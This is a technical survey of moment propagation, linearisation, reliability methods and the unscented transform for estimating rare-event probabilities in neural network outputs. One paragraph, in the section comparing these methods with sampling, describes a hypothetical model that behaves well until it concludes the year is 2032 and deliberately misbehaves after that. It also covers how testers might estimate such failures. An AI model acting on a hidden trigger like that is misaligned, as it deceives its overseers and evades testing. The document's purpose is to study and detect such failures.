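# Moment propagation through neural networks and the estimation of tail probabilities

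## What moment propagation computes and what a tail estimate demands

Moment propagation calculates how a neural network's output varies when its input is random, without running the network on random inputs. It first reduces the input distribution to its mean, variances and covariances, and sometimes other statistics. It then applies formulas to these statistics one layer at a time to estimate the same statistics for the output. Engineers use it to find out how much noise in the input changes a prediction, and statisticians use it to train networks that give an error bar with each answer.

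For those purposes, a good estimate of the typical spread is usually enough. Estimating a tail probability, the probability that an output exceeds a threshold far from its typical values, requires much more. The event might happen on one input in a million, while the mean and variance are determined almost entirely by the other 999,999.

### One layer at a time

The standard setting is a feedforward network (or multilayer perceptron), in which numbers pass through a series of layers in one direction. Each neuron takes a weighted sum of the previous layer's outputs, its pre-activation, and applies a nonlinear activation function to it. The usual choice in this literature is the rectified linear unit, ReLU, which keeps positive numbers and turns negative ones into zero: ReLU(z) = max(z, 0). The weights stay fixed while the input varies. Wu, Lecomte and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating the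 expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling*, for instance, take as input a vector of independent Gaussian numbers, each with mean 0 and variance 1. (In Bayesian networks the weights are random as well, which adds some terms to the formulas.)

Let x be the vector that enters a layer, with mean μ and covariance matrix Σ, and let z = Wx + b be the pre-activations, where W holds the weights and b the constant offsets. Then

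mean of z = Wμ + b, and covariance of z = WΣWᵀ.

Both formulas follow from the linearity of averages and are exact for any distribution with a finite variance, Gaussian or not. Convolutions, average pooling and batch normalisation are also linear, so they need no special treatment, as Petersen, Mishra and colleagues (2024) note in *Uncertainty Quantification via Stable Distribution Propagation*.

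The problem starts at the activation function, because the mean and variance of a ReLU's input do not determine the mean of its output. A standard normal input has mean 0 and variance 1, and its mean after the ReLU is about 0.40. An input that is +1 or −1 with equal probability has the same mean and variance, but its mean after the ReLU is 0.5. To compute the output mean from the input mean and variance, a method therefore has to assume something about the shape of the input distribution.

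Most methods assume that a layer's pre-activations are jointly Gaussian. Wright, Nakahira and Moura (2024), in *An Analytic Solution to Covariance Propagation in Neural Networks*, describe the usual loop: apply the two linear formulas, use the Gaussian assumption to compute the mean and covariance of the activations, pass these to the next layer, and repeat. Replacing a layer's true distribution with a Gaussian that has the same estimated mean and covariance is called the Gaussian closure. Its justification is loosely based on the central limit theorem, since a pre-activation in a wide layer is a sum of many terms, and such sums tend towards a Gaussian. Wright and colleagues list a theory of when the approximation applies as an open question.

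When the input is Gaussian, the first hidden layer needs no closure, because a linear function of a Gaussian is Gaussian. Moment propagation therefore computes the output mean and covariance of a network with one hidden layer exactly, at least for activation functions whose Gaussian averages have a formula. Approximation begins at the second hidden layer.

Every method shares the linear step, so the methods differ only in how they handle the nonlinear step and what they carry forward from it. The second choice can matter as much as the first. For example, if the outputs of two neurons each have variance 1 and their correlation is 0.5, their sum has variance 3. The diagonal approximation, which keeps each neuron's variance but sets the covariances to zero, takes much less computation but gives a variance of 2, so it underestimates the standard deviation by 18%.

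### From moments to a probability

Suppose the calculation ends with an output of mean m and standard deviation s. The Gaussian tail formula converts these into a probability of exceeding a threshold t:

P(output > t) ≈ Q((t − m)/s),

where Q(k) is the probability that a normal variable lands more than k standard deviations above its mean. Q(4) is 0.0032%, or about one in 32,000, and Q(4.75) is about one in a million. Comparisons between outputs fit the same formula. A classifier ranks a wrong label above the right one when the difference between two of its outputs turns positive, and that difference is one more linear step, so its mean and variance follow from the propagated mean and covariance.

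A mean and a standard deviation alone, though, barely constrain the tail probability. By Cantelli's inequality, the probability of a value k or more standard deviations above the mean can be as large as 1/(1 + k²). At four standard deviations that is 1/17, or 5.9%, some 1,900 times the Gaussian figure. A distribution reaches this limit if it takes a value four standard deviations above its mean with probability 1/17 and a quarter of a standard deviation below it otherwise. The smallest possible probability is zero, as in the coin toss. To guarantee a probability of at most one in a million using Cantelli's inequality, a designer would have to put the threshold 1,000 standard deviations above the mean. The tail formula gives a small number because it assumes a Gaussian distribution, and the moments only set the scale.

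Networks seldom produce distributions as contrived as Cantelli's extreme case, but the Gaussian tail formula can be far off even for a single ReLU. If the ReLU's input is standard normal, its output exceeds 3 with probability 0.135%. The formula gives 0.00042%, about 320 times too low, even with the output's exact mean and standard deviation (about 0.40 and 0.58). The formula can also overestimate the probability. Kuang and Lin (2026), in *Exact Gaussian Moment Matching for Residual Networks*, construct a hidden neuron that outputs 0 or 2 with equal probability, followed by a test of whether its value is above 3. The neuron never passes the test, but a Gaussian with the same mean and variance (both 1) passes 2.3% of the time.

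Sums over many neurons soften this, but the central limit theorem does its work in the middle of a distribution first and in the tails last. A gamma distribution with a skewness of 0.1 is hard to tell from a bell curve on a plot, and yet it places about 2.5 times as much probability beyond four standard deviations as a Gaussian does. (Cumulant methods carry skewness and further statistics of that kind forward in order to correct for it.)

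### Small errors in the spread

Now suppose the output really is Gaussian, so that the shape is no longer an issue. The estimate still depends steeply on the standard deviation. If the method underestimates it by 5%, a threshold at four standard deviations appears to lie at 4.21, and the estimated probability drops about 2.5-fold. An underestimate of 10% lowers it about 7-fold. The farther out the threshold, the worse this gets:

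| True distance of the threshold, in standard deviations | True probability | Estimate too low by, if the standard deviation is 5% too small | Estimate too low by, if it is 10% too small |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1 in 740 | 1.7-fold | 3.1-fold |
| 4 | 1 in 32,000 | 2.5-fold | 7-fold |
| 4.75 | 1 in a million | 3.6-fold | 16-fold |
| 6 | 1 in a billion | 7-fold | 75-fold |

The cause is the squared distance in the exponent of the Gaussian density. At a threshold k standard deviations above the mean, each 1% error in the standard deviation changes the tail probability by roughly (k² + 1)% when errors are small, or 17% at four standard deviations. The estimate is less sensitive to errors in the mean. If the mean is too low by a tenth of a standard deviation, the estimate at the same threshold falls by a factor of 1.5.

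Are errors of this size realistic? Wright and colleagues compared their computed variances with the variances of 75,000 random samples. For random fully connected networks of eight layers, the sampled variance was on average 1.6% larger than the computed one. An error of that size makes the standard deviation 0.8% too small and costs only about 13% of the probability at four standard deviations, which hardly anyone would mind. They ran an older approximation for comparison, and on one output of a small digit classifier the sampled variance averaged 1.73 times the computed one. Carried into the tail formula, that ratio is a 450-fold underestimate. (Both conversions assume a Gaussian output. Wright and colleagues reported the mean and variance, not tail probabilities.)

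### What the usual accuracy measures leave out

Papers on moment propagation mostly evaluate their methods by the distance between the estimated output distribution and the true one. This distance can be small even when the estimated probability of a rare event is far off. Suppose a network's output follows a standard normal distribution except on one input in 10,000, where a rarely active part of the network pushes the output to 5. The true probability of exceeding 4.75 is then about one in 10,000, but a standard normal approximation gives about one in a million, which is a hundred times too low.

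Total variation distance is the largest gap between the probabilities that two distributions assign to the same event. Here it is 0.0001, so the error in any tail probability is at most 0.0001, but that can be 100 times the size of a probability of 0.000001. The distance is also hard to measure finely enough. Petersen and colleagues use a million samples as ground truth for a small trained network, and only about one of them would fall in a one-in-a-million tail.

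Choosing an approximation by total variation can remove the tail altogether. Petersen and colleagues prove that when a Gaussian with a negative mean passes through a ReLU, the best Gaussian approximation by this measure is a point mass at zero. With an input mean of −1 and a standard deviation of 1, the true output is positive 16% of the time, but the optimal approximation gives that event zero probability. The choice is sensible for their aim, which was to put as much probability as possible in exactly the right place.

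Wasserstein distance measures how much probability has to move, and how far, to turn one distribution into another. A remote outlier therefore counts for more than a near one, but its distance is still multiplied by its probability. Moving one ten-thousandth of the probability across five standard deviations contributes 0.0005 of a standard deviation.

The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence is the average, over draws from the true distribution, of the logarithm of the ratio between the true density and the approximate one. The ratio is promising for judging tail estimates, but the average gives almost no weight to events that almost never happen. If a region has a true probability of one in a million and the approximation makes it a hundred times rarer, the shortfall may add only about 0.000005 to the divergence. The Alignment Research Center's *Estimating Tail Risk in Neural Networks* (2024)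 raises this as an obstacle to its own programme, since a feature of the network that signals lethal outcomes could be decisive for the tail but "almost useless for modeling behavior on typical inputs". The problem affects the choice of an approximation as well as its grading, because the Gaussian that matches the true mean and covariance minimises the KL divergence from the truth among all Gaussians. Moment matching is therefore optimal by a criterion that gives the tail almost no weight.

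Some papers compute the KL divergence between two fitted Gaussians, which discards even more information. Kuang and Lin compare the Gaussian from their method with a Gaussian that has the true mean and covariance. They offer this as a test of the moments and check the shape with Wasserstein distance, which is reasonable. In the made-up case, the divergence between the standard normal and the Gaussian with the true moments is about 0.0000016. With perfectly computed moments, the divergence would be zero, and the tail formula would still give about one in a million.

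A suitable measure of error has to depend on the ratio between the true probability p and the estimate q. *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* (Wu and Hilton, 2024), which studies the problem in small language models, uses the Itakura–Saito loss, p/q − ln(p/q) − 1. The paper contrasts this with squared error, which is negligible when the true probability is 10⁻¹⁰⁰ and the estimate is 10⁻¹⁰, even though the estimate is off by 90 orders of magnitude. The Itakura–Saito loss also penalizes underestimates more heavily than overestimates. A hundredfold underestimate gives a loss of about 94 and a hundredfold overestimate about 3.6, which is a reasonable bias for anyone more worried about missing a danger than about a false alarm.

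### The comparison with sampling

The obvious alternative to moment propagation is Monte Carlo sampling, which draws N random inputs, runs the network on each and averages the results. It is hard to beat for estimating ordinary averages. Wu and colleagues express the mean squared error as a fraction of the output's variance, and on that scale the error with N samples is exactly 1/N, regardless of the network's depth or the shape of the output distribution.

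Rare events are where it becomes expensive. The quantity to average is now 1 when the event happens and 0 when it does not, and its variance is p(1 − p), which is close to p when p is small. The estimate therefore has a standard deviation of about √(p/N), and dividing by p gives a relative error of about

1/√(Np).

Estimating a one-in-a-million probability to within 10% takes 100 million random samples. With only N = 1/p samples, where p is the probability, the relative error is 100%, and there is a 37% chance of not seeing the event at all. Wu and colleagues observe that with fewer samples than that, sampling does worse on average than guessing zero, because the rare run that includes a hit overshoots so badly. Runs without a hit return zero, as Wu and Hilton note, whether the probability is 10⁻¹⁰ or 10⁻²⁰. A run with no hits in N draws shows with 95% confidence that p is below about 3/N,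 but it cannot distinguish between values below that bound. Moment propagation takes the same amount of computation to estimate 10⁻²⁰ as 10⁻², but nothing in the calculation indicates when the estimate is wrong.

Much of the recent interest in such small probabilities comes from AI safety. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, by Angell, Singhal and colleagues, points out that people query language models billions of times a day, so even rare worst-case behaviours will occur. Distribution shift is another worry, because a failure too rare to appear in a billion test runs can become common once the inputs change, particularly if somebody is choosing them to cause it. The standard remedy is to search for inputs that cause the failure and train on them, which does not help when nobody can find one. *Low probability estimation*, Hilton's 2025 talk on the Alignment Research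 Center's work, gives the example of a model that behaves well until it concludes that the year is 2032. Testers may be unable to forge a convincing newspaper from 2032, but they could randomise enough details that a tiny fraction of the forgeries would convince the model, and then estimate the probability of failure over all the forgeries. The estimate would not have to be very precise, because the Alignment Research Center expects a model that deliberately misbehaves to do so at a far higher rate than one that fails by accident. A 7-fold error might therefore be tolerable, but not a 10,000-fold one. The Center also concedes that any such estimate holds only for the input distribution the analyst wrote down, and may be a poor guide to how often the failure happens in practice.

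## Linearisation, at the mean and at the likeliest failure (from the 1960s)

The oldest way to carry a distribution through a nonlinear function is to replace the function with a linear one, for which the mean and covariance formulas are exact. Statisticians call this the delta method, and it is also the prediction step of the extended Kalman filter, which NASA engineers developed in the 1960s for spacecraft navigation. Both use the tangent at the mean input. Structural engineers, who estimate small probabilities such as that of a bridge collapsing, later moved the tangent to the most likely point of failure, which suits tail probabilities much better.

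### The tangent at the mean

Let J be the network's Jacobian at the mean input μ, meaning the matrix of derivatives of every output with respect to every input. Close to μ, f(x) is roughly f(μ) + J(x − μ), so

output mean ≈ f(μ), and output covariance ≈ JΣJᵀ.

The estimated mean is the network's output at the mean input. By the chain rule, J is the product of the layers' Jacobians, so one calculation for the whole network gives the same answer as going layer by layer and doesn't require storing the covariances between hidden neurons. Petersen and colleagues say this takes about as many network evaluations as there are inputs or outputs, whichever is fewer. A single output requires one gradient. If the input noise is independent with standard deviation σ, the output's standard deviation is σ times the length of that gradient.

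In a ReLU network, the tangent at the mean input treats each neuron as always on if its pre-activation there is positive, and always off if it is negative. This makes the whole network linear, so the approximation needs no Gaussian closure. It is exact for every input that leaves each neuron on the same side of zero as at the mean, so all of the error comes from neurons that switch.

In *Uncertainty Propagation in Deep Neural Networks Using Extended Kalman Filtering*, Titensky, Jananthan and Kepner (2018) treated the layers of a network as the time steps of a Kalman filter. They trained a ReLU network with five hidden layers of 256 neurons to recognise handwritten digits, took one image of a 9, and added noise with a standard deviation of 0.05 to each pixel (on a scale from 0 to 1). The estimated standard deviations of the ten outputs were very similar to those from 5,000 random samples.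 This result is encouraging, but it covers only one image and modest noise. In a badly trained network (56.1% accuracy), the neurons feeding some outputs were off, so the estimated variance of those outputs was zero for every input. The Gaussian tail formula can then return only 0 or 1.

*Uncertainty propagation in feed-forward neural network models* (Diamzon and Venturi, 2025) reports a harder test. The networks have up to 20 layers and approximate a nonlinear operator from calculus. They use a leaky ReLU, which multiplies negative numbers by 0.01 instead of setting them to zero. Even under large perturbations, the estimated correlations between outputs were within 0.05 of the values from 100,000 samples. But from a noise amplitude of 1 upwards, some of the true output distributions became lopsided and had heavier tails than the linearised network predicted.

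Linearisation can also get the variance badly wrong. Kuang and Lin give the example Y = sin(X), where X is normal with mean 0 and variance σ². The slope of the sine at 0 is 1, so linearisation estimates the variance of Y as σ², which grows without limit as σ increases. The true variance is (1 − exp(−2σ²))/2, which tends to 1/2. The estimate is only 1% off at σ = 0.1, but at σ = 3 it is 9, while the true variance is about 0.5. The Gaussian tail formula then gives a 25% probability that the sine exceeds 2, although a sine never exceeds 1. If the mean of X is π/2 instead, the tangent is flat and the estimated variance is zero.

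Kuang and Lin prove, for one layer with a smooth activation function, that as the noise shrinks, halving the input's standard deviation reduces linearisation's error about 4-fold, compared with 16-fold for a Gaussian with the layer's exact mean and covariance. Exact matching was also the more accurate of the two at small variances in their 108-case benchmark. Linearisation mainly misses a shift in the mean, because noise raises the average output of a function that curves upwards but not that of its tangent. However, the theorem measures error by the averages of smooth functions of the output, so it does not directly cover tail probabilities, which are averages of step functions.

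### Stable distribution propagation

Petersen and colleagues use the same tangent for inputs that need not be Gaussian. Their method, stable distribution propagation, relies on families of distributions that, like the Gaussian family, are closed under addition. The Cauchy distribution also belongs to such a family, but its tails are so heavy that it has no mean or variance, so moment matching cannot handle it. Linearisation still works because it needs only a location and a scale. For independent Cauchy inputs, the output's scale is the sum of the input scales, each multiplied by the absolute value of the output's derivative with respect to that input.

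This does extend the method, but the output's heavy tail comes entirely from the assumed input. A Cauchy variable is more than four scale units above its centre 7.8% of the time. An analyst who switches from Gaussian to Cauchy noise therefore gets a far larger tail probability from the same Jacobian, without learning anything new about the network.

For a single ReLU, Petersen and colleagues prove that the tangent gives the best Gaussian approximation in total variation distance. When the mean pre-activation is negative, this approximation is a point mass at zero, which discards the upper tail. When the mean is zero or positive, it is the unchanged input distribution. This misplaces only the negative values, which the ReLU turns into zeros, so the upper tail is exact. With a standard normal input, the linearised ReLU therefore gives the correct probability of exceeding 3, unlike the Gaussian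 with the exact output moments.

The theorem covers one neuron, and the evidence for deeper networks is experimental. It comes mostly from small classifiers trained on the Iris data, which has four flower measurements as inputs and three species as outputs. The table gives the overlap between the estimated and true output distributions (one minus the total variation distance) for networks with four ReLU layers of 100 neurons. Deterministic variational inference is a method that takes more computation and carries an approximate covariance matrix through each layer.

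| Standard deviation of input noise | Linearisation | Deterministic variational inference | Linearisation, diagonal approximation | Moment matching, diagonal approximation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.98 | 0.97 | 0.24 | 0.26 |
| 1 | 0.87 | 0.85 | 0.22 | 0.22 |
| 10 | 0.76 | 0.70 | 0.22 | 0.20 |
| 1,000 | 0.68 | 0.53 | 0.22 | 0.17 |

Petersen and colleagues present this as evidence that their method beats moment matching with the diagonal approximation, and it does, by a wide margin. But linearisation does just as badly when it drops the covariances, so the margin is mostly due to the diagonal approximation and is weak evidence on whether to linearise or match moments. The comparison with deterministic variational inference is more informative, and its result depends on depth. Deterministic variational inference leads by 0.90 to 0.86 with a single ReLU layer and noise of 10, but linearisation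 leads by 0.76 to 0.62 with 24 layers and noise of 1.

For tails, the ratios of estimated to true standard deviation in the four-layer networks are more useful. At noise of 0.1, linearisation's estimates are within 1% of the true value on all three outputs, while those of the two diagonal methods are only 1% to 4% of the true value. At noise of 1, linearisation's ratios range from 0.92 to 1.02. If the outputs were Gaussian, a ratio of 0.92 would make the estimated probability at four standard deviations 4 times too low. At noise of 10, linearisation roughly doubles the standard deviation and gives an event with a true probability of one in 32,000 an estimated probability of 2% to 4%. Deterministic variational inference underestimates the standard deviation and puts the probability of the same event below one in a billion.

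Petersen and colleagues also ran ResNet-18, an 18-layer image classifier, on 500 small photographs from CIFAR-10. At noise of 0.01, the total variation distance between the estimated and true distributions over classes averaged 0.0007 for linearisation and 0.021 for diagonal moment matching. At noise of 0.1, the averages were much closer, at 0.037 for linearisation and 0.044 for moment matching. They estimated the true distributions from 5,000 samples per image, too few to check probabilities much below one in a thousand. Linearisation with covariances took 25 times as long as running the network normally.

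### The tangent at the likeliest failure

Reducing the input noise makes linearisation's moments more accurate, but it can make the tail estimate worse. Suppose f(x) = x + x²/2, the input is Gaussian with mean 0 and standard deviation 0.25, and the threshold is 1.5. The tangent at the mean is x, which gives an output standard deviation of 0.25, within 2% of the true value. This puts the threshold six standard deviations from the mean, so the estimated probability of exceeding it is about one in a billion. But f reaches 1.5 at x = 1, four standard deviations from the mean, so the true probability is about one in 32,000. A Gaussian with the exact output mean and variance would still give an estimate almost 9,000 times too low. Halving the input's standard deviation reduces the error in the output standard deviation to 0.4%, but the linearised probability is then too low by 17 orders of magnitude.

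The remedy is to take the tangent at x = 1, where failure begins. In 1974 Hasofer and Lind proposed a measure of structural safety based on this idea, because they wanted one that would not depend on how an engineer wrote the failure condition. In the example, f > 1.5 and exp(f) > exp(1.5) describe the same event, and the first failing input is x = 1 for both. Yet linearising at the mean places the threshold six standard deviations away when applied to f and 13.9 when applied to exp(f).

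The first-order reliability method, as engineers now call it, has three steps:

1. Standardise the input. Write x = μ + Lu, where LLᵀ = Σ, so that the components of u are independent standard normal variables.
2. Find the failing u that is nearest to the origin, and call its distance β. The Gaussian density depends only on the distance from the origin and falls as it grows, so this is also the most probable failing point.
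3. Replace the boundary of the failure region with its tangent plane at that point. The component of u perpendicular to the plane is standard normal, so the estimated probability is Q(β).

Here β = 4, and the estimate is correct to many digits. The second step is an optimisation problem that gradients help to solve, and it takes about as much work for a probability of 10⁻¹² as for 10⁻³.

The distance β by itself guarantees very little. Every point farther from the origin than β could be a failure, and in an image with 3,072 pixel values a typical u is about 55 from the origin, so with β = 4 failure would be almost certain. The estimate relies on the failure region being close to a half-space. The second-order reliability method corrects for curvature. If κ₁, κ₂ and so on are the curvatures of the boundary at the nearest failing point, positive where it bends away from the origin, Breitung's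 formula is

P ≈ Q(β) × 1/√(1 + βκ₁) × 1/√(1 + βκ₂) × …,

with one factor for each direction along the boundary.

When an input has thousands of components, slight curvatures add up. Suppose the boundary for such an image bends away in every direction with a radius of 1,000, which is 250 times β. For a typical input, the other 3,071 components of u together move the boundary about 1.5 units farther out. The true probability is then about 2,000 times lower than Q(4), but the second-order formula gives a value only 460 times lower. The formula describes the boundary near the most probable failing point, and most failing inputs are far from that point.

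Two other problems make the estimate too low. First, there may be several failure regions, and Q(β) covers only the nearest. With two regions at the same distance, the estimate is about half what it should be. Second, the search may stop at a failing point that is not the nearest. That point is farther away than β, so the error always lowers the estimate. If the nearest failing point is at distance 4, stopping at 4.5 lowers the estimate by a factor of 9, and stopping at 5 lowers it by a factor of 110.

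### Adversarial examples as failure points

In *Probabilistic Adversarial Training* (2026), a classifier fails when any wrong label's score reaches the correct label's. The nearest failing input is then an adversarial example, an input changed as little as possible to fool the network. Researchers have spent years building attacks that find such inputs, so many of the tools for the first-order method already existed.

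Ford, Gilmer and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise*, tested the half-space assumption on image classifiers. They inverted the formula to predict that if a fraction p of noisy copies of an image are misclassified, the nearest error should lie at a distance of σQ⁻¹(p). An error rate of 1% at σ = 0.1, for example, implies an error at distance 0.23. For each test image they found the noise level that produced a 1% error rate, then searched for the nearest error with projected gradient descent, a standard attack. For most images, the error they found was close to the predicted distance. The largest departures were in a network trained to resist attacks, whose errors lay farther away than predicted.

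An error rate of 1% is hardly a tail, though, and agreement in distance is a lenient test. Overestimating the distance by 20% makes the estimated probability 4 times too low when the truth is 1%, but 170 times too low when it is one in a million. Ford and colleagues report enough about two images to estimate the error rate from the distance and compare it with the reported rate. On an ImageNet photograph with σ = 0.08, the attack found an error at distance 0.189. Q(0.189/0.08) is 0.9%, and the measured rate of that error was 0.1%, so the estimate is 9 times too high. On a CIFAR-10 image with σ = 0.04, the attack found an error at 0.159, which gives 0.0035% against a reported 0.21%, or 60 times too low. (The reported figures for this image are not quite consistent, because the predicted distance of 0.081 corresponds to an error rate of 2.1%, which would make the estimate 600 times too low.)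 A boundary that bends away from the image would explain the first result, and an attack that missed a nearer error would explain the second.

Ford and colleagues use the Gaussian isoperimetric inequality, which implies that, for any network, p is at most Q(d/σ), where d is the median distance from a noisy copy of the image to its nearest error. This bound was close to an equality for the five models they examined. It is guaranteed only if d is computed from true distances. An attack can overestimate d, which makes the calculated bound too low.

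Others use the failing point for importance sampling. They draw inputs around it, where failures are common, and weight each one by its likelihood under the original distribution divided by its likelihood under the new one. This removes the half-space assumption but requires running the network many times. Thales Group's software package *Statistical Reliability ML* offers both this and the first-order method, and can use adversarial attacks to find the point. Tit and Furon (2024), in *Fast Reliability Estimation for Neural Networks with Adversarial Attack-Driven Importance Sampling*, report accurate estimates on handwritten digits and CIFAR-10, but acknowledge that the method depends on the quality of the attack and cannot handle images as large as ImageNet's. Bai, Huang and colleagues address the missed minimum by using mixed-integer programming, which can represent whether a ReLU is on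 or off as an integer variable, to find a set of failing points that guides the sampling.

### The steepest direction

We can work out what controls the far tail for ReLU networks without biases. Scaling the input by any c ≥ 0 scales the output by the same factor, so f(cx) = c f(x). Let the input x be standard Gaussian, and write it as x = rv, where r is its length and v is a unit vector giving its direction. Then r and v are independent, and f(x) = r f(v). Let s be the largest value of f(v) over all directions, and assume s > 0.

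The output cannot exceed t unless r exceeds t/s. Hence β = t/s, and

P(f > t) ≤ P(r > t/s).

For a bound in the other direction, choose any small ε. Because f is continuous, the directions in which f(v) is above s − ε make up some positive fraction a of the sphere, so

P(f > t) ≥ a × P(r > t/(s − ε)).

The squared length r² has a chi-squared distribution, for which −log P(r > R) grows like R²/2, however many inputs there are. The fraction a does not depend on t, so it stops mattering as t grows, and ε can be as small as one likes. Together the bounds give

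−log P(f > t) ≈ t²/(2s²) for large t.

(Biases and a nonzero input mean do not change this limit, provided s is computed with the biases removed.)

The first-order estimate Q(t/s) has the same exponent, whereas a Gaussian with the output's true standard deviation d has the exponent t²/(2d²). The standard deviation averages over all inputs and s depends on a single direction, so the two need not agree. When they differ, the factor by which the Gaussian tail formula is wrong grows without limit as t increases. For a single ReLU, s is 1 and d is 0.58, and the formula's underestimate grows from 320-fold at a threshold of 3 to about two trillion-fold at 6. Linearising at the mean does not help, because the mean input, zero, puts every neuron exactly at its kink, where there is no tangent.

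A network with three inputs shows how well a steep direction can hide from the variance:

f(x) = x₁ + 2 ReLU(x₂ − 1000|x₃|).

ReLUs can produce both x₁ and |x₃|. The second term is active on only about one input in 3,000. It raises the variance only from 1 to 1.0009, but it raises s from 1 to √5, or about 2.24.

| Threshold | True probability | Gaussian tail formula, exact moments | First-order reliability method |
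|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 4.5 × 10⁻⁵ | 3.2 × 10⁻⁵ | 3.7 × 10⁻² |
| 6 | 1.0 × 10⁻⁶ | 1.0 × 10⁻⁹ | 3.6 × 10⁻³ |
| 12 | 6 × 10⁻¹² | 2 × 10⁻³³ | 4 × 10⁻⁸ |

At a threshold of 4 the Gaussian estimate is nearly right, so a test there would not reveal the problem. The estimate is a thousand times too low at 6 and 21 orders of magnitude too low at 12. The first-order method is poor throughout, because it assumes a half-space and the failure region around the nearest point is a thin sliver. But its error grows slowly, from about 800-fold to 6,000-fold, and is on the safe side because the method overestimates the probability of failure.

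The first-order method does not always err on the safe side. Take 100 inputs and let f be the sum of their absolute values divided by 10. Again s is 1, but there are now 2¹⁰⁰ equally steep directions, one for each combination of signs, and each leads to an equally near failing point. At four standard deviations above the mean, the true probability is about one in 13,000. The Gaussian tail formula gives a value 2.4 times too low, and the first-order method gives about 10⁻²⁵. The limit t²/(2s²) also holds for this network, but it describes the tail well only at probabilities too small to matter. When a network's output sums many similar contributions, the variance can be the better guide at probabilities near one in a million, but it is useless there if the network has a single strong and rarely active direction.

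## The unscented transform (from 1995)

The unscented transform runs the original network on a few inputs chosen to represent the input distribution, then takes the weighted mean and covariance of the outputs. Linearisation instead keeps the input distribution and simplifies the network. Julier, Uhlmann and Durrant-Whyte proposed the transform for Kalman filters in *A new approach for filtering nonlinear systems* (1995), arguing that a distribution is easier to approximate than an arbitrary function. The transform needs no derivatives, so it works on any program that turns inputs into outputs.

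### Sigma points and weights

Suppose the input has n components, with mean μ and covariance Σ = LLᵀ, and let Lᵢ be the i-th column of L. Julier and Uhlmann (1997), in *A New Extension of the Kalman Filter to Nonlinear Systems*, use 2n + 1 inputs, known as sigma points:

- the mean μ, with weight κ/(n + κ);
- the points μ + √(n + κ) Lᵢ and μ − √(n + κ) Lᵢ for each i from 1 to n, with weight 1/(2(n + κ)) each.

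The weights add up to 1, and the weighted points have exactly the mean μ and the covariance Σ. The parameter κ sets how far the points lie from μ. If the input components are independent, the natural choice of L is diagonal, and each point except the first differs from μ in a single component, by √(n + κ) standard deviations. For Gaussian inputs, Julier and Uhlmann suggest n + κ = 3 because this also makes each component's fourth moment correct.

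Their example converts a sonar measurement of a target 1 m away to x and y coordinates. The sonar measures distance well (a standard deviation of 2 cm) and direction badly (15°). Errors in direction spread the estimated position along an arc, so the average position is only 96.7 cm away. Linearisation puts it at 1 m, while the five sigma points give the right mean to within the width of a line on their graph. The true spread along the line of sight is 5.1 cm, compared with 2 cm from linearisation and 5.2 cm from the sigma points. The sigma-point estimate depends on κ, however, and falls to 3.9 cm when κ = 0.

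### Which averages are exact

Prüher, Karvonen and colleagues (2018) note in *Improved Calibration of Numerical Integration Error in Sigma-Point Filters* that, for a Gaussian input, the weighted sum gives the exact average of any polynomial of total degree three or less. The estimated mean is therefore exact if the function is at most cubic. The variance also requires the average of the function's square, which has twice the degree, so it is guaranteed to be exact only for linear functions. Linearisation has the same guarantee for the variance.

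The product x₁x₂ of two independent standard normal inputs has variance 1, but the unscented transform can estimate it as zero, because every sigma point lies on one of the two axes, where the product is zero. Rotating L by 45° gives an equally valid set of points and an estimate of 1.5. Julier, Uhlmann and Durrant-Whyte (2000), in *A New Method for the Nonlinear Transformation of Means and Covariances*, acknowledge that some moments are "missed out" and that the choice of L affects the error. They see no general way to exploit that choice, because doing so would require knowing the function's higher derivatives.

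### Negative weights and the scaled version

With more than three inputs, the rule n + κ = 3 makes κ negative. For ten inputs, the centre point has a weight of −7/3, and the estimated variance can be negative. For example, the sum of the squares of ten standard normal inputs has a variance of 20, but the sigma points give −70. To fix this, Julier and colleagues measure deviations from the centre point's output instead of from the estimated mean. This rules out negative variances and changes the estimate in this example to 30.

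Setting κ = 0 avoids negative weights, but the points then lie √n standard deviations out. Julier (2002), in *The Scaled Unscented Transformation*, argues that such distant points pick up "non-local effects", and pulls them towards the mean by a factor α. To preserve the covariance, the outer weights are multiplied by 1/α², and the centre weight w₀ becomes w₀/α² + 1 − 1/α². The covariance formula gains a term, (1 − α² + β) times the squared difference between the centre point's output and the estimated mean, with β = 2 recommended for Gaussian inputs. The covariance is then always valid if the original weights were non-negative. According to Kuang and Lin, most people now mean this version when they refer to the unscented transform, and *Unscented KalmanNet* (2026) still describes it with the same three parameters and κ commonly set to 0.

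With α = 0.001, the smallest value in Julier's example, and κ = 0, the centre weight is −999,999 and the other weights add up to a million. The method is now estimating second derivatives at the mean from small differences. For a smooth function this supplies the shift in the mean that linearisation leaves out. A ReLU network, however, consists of linear pieces. If all the points fall on one piece, the result is identical to linearisation. If the mean input lies on a kink, the result can be absurd. Consider again the sum of the absolute values of 100 standard normal inputs, divided by 10:

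| Method | Estimated mean | Estimated variance |
|---|---|---|
| Exact values | 7.98 | 0.36 |
| Sigma points, κ = 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Sigma points, n + κ = 3 | 5.77 | −32 |
| Scaled, α = 0.001, β = 2, κ = 0 | 1,000 | 2,000,000 |

In the second row, each point has one input at ±10 and the rest at zero, so the output is always 1. In the last row, the outputs shrink in proportion to α while the weights grow by 1/α², so the estimated mean is 1/α. An input mean of zero is not exotic. (Kuang and Lin's benchmark has the scaled version far behind the original when the input variance is large.)

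### The whole network or one layer at a time

Applying the transform once to the whole network takes 2n + 1 runs, where n is the number of inputs. An image with 3,072 pixel values needs 6,145 runs, whereas linearisation needs one gradient per output. But the transform requires no Gaussian closure between layers, because each point passes through the real network from start to finish.

The layer-by-layer version chooses new points at every layer from the estimated mean and covariance. It needs the closure, and a layer of 2,048 neurons requires 4,097 points and a new L. The computation needed for L grows with the cube of the width. The usual shortcut is the diagonal approximation, with three points for each neuron. *Few-sample Variational Inference of Bayesian Neural Networks with Arbitrary Nonlinearities* (2024) used the transform to carry means and variances through the nonlinear layers of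 networks with random weights.

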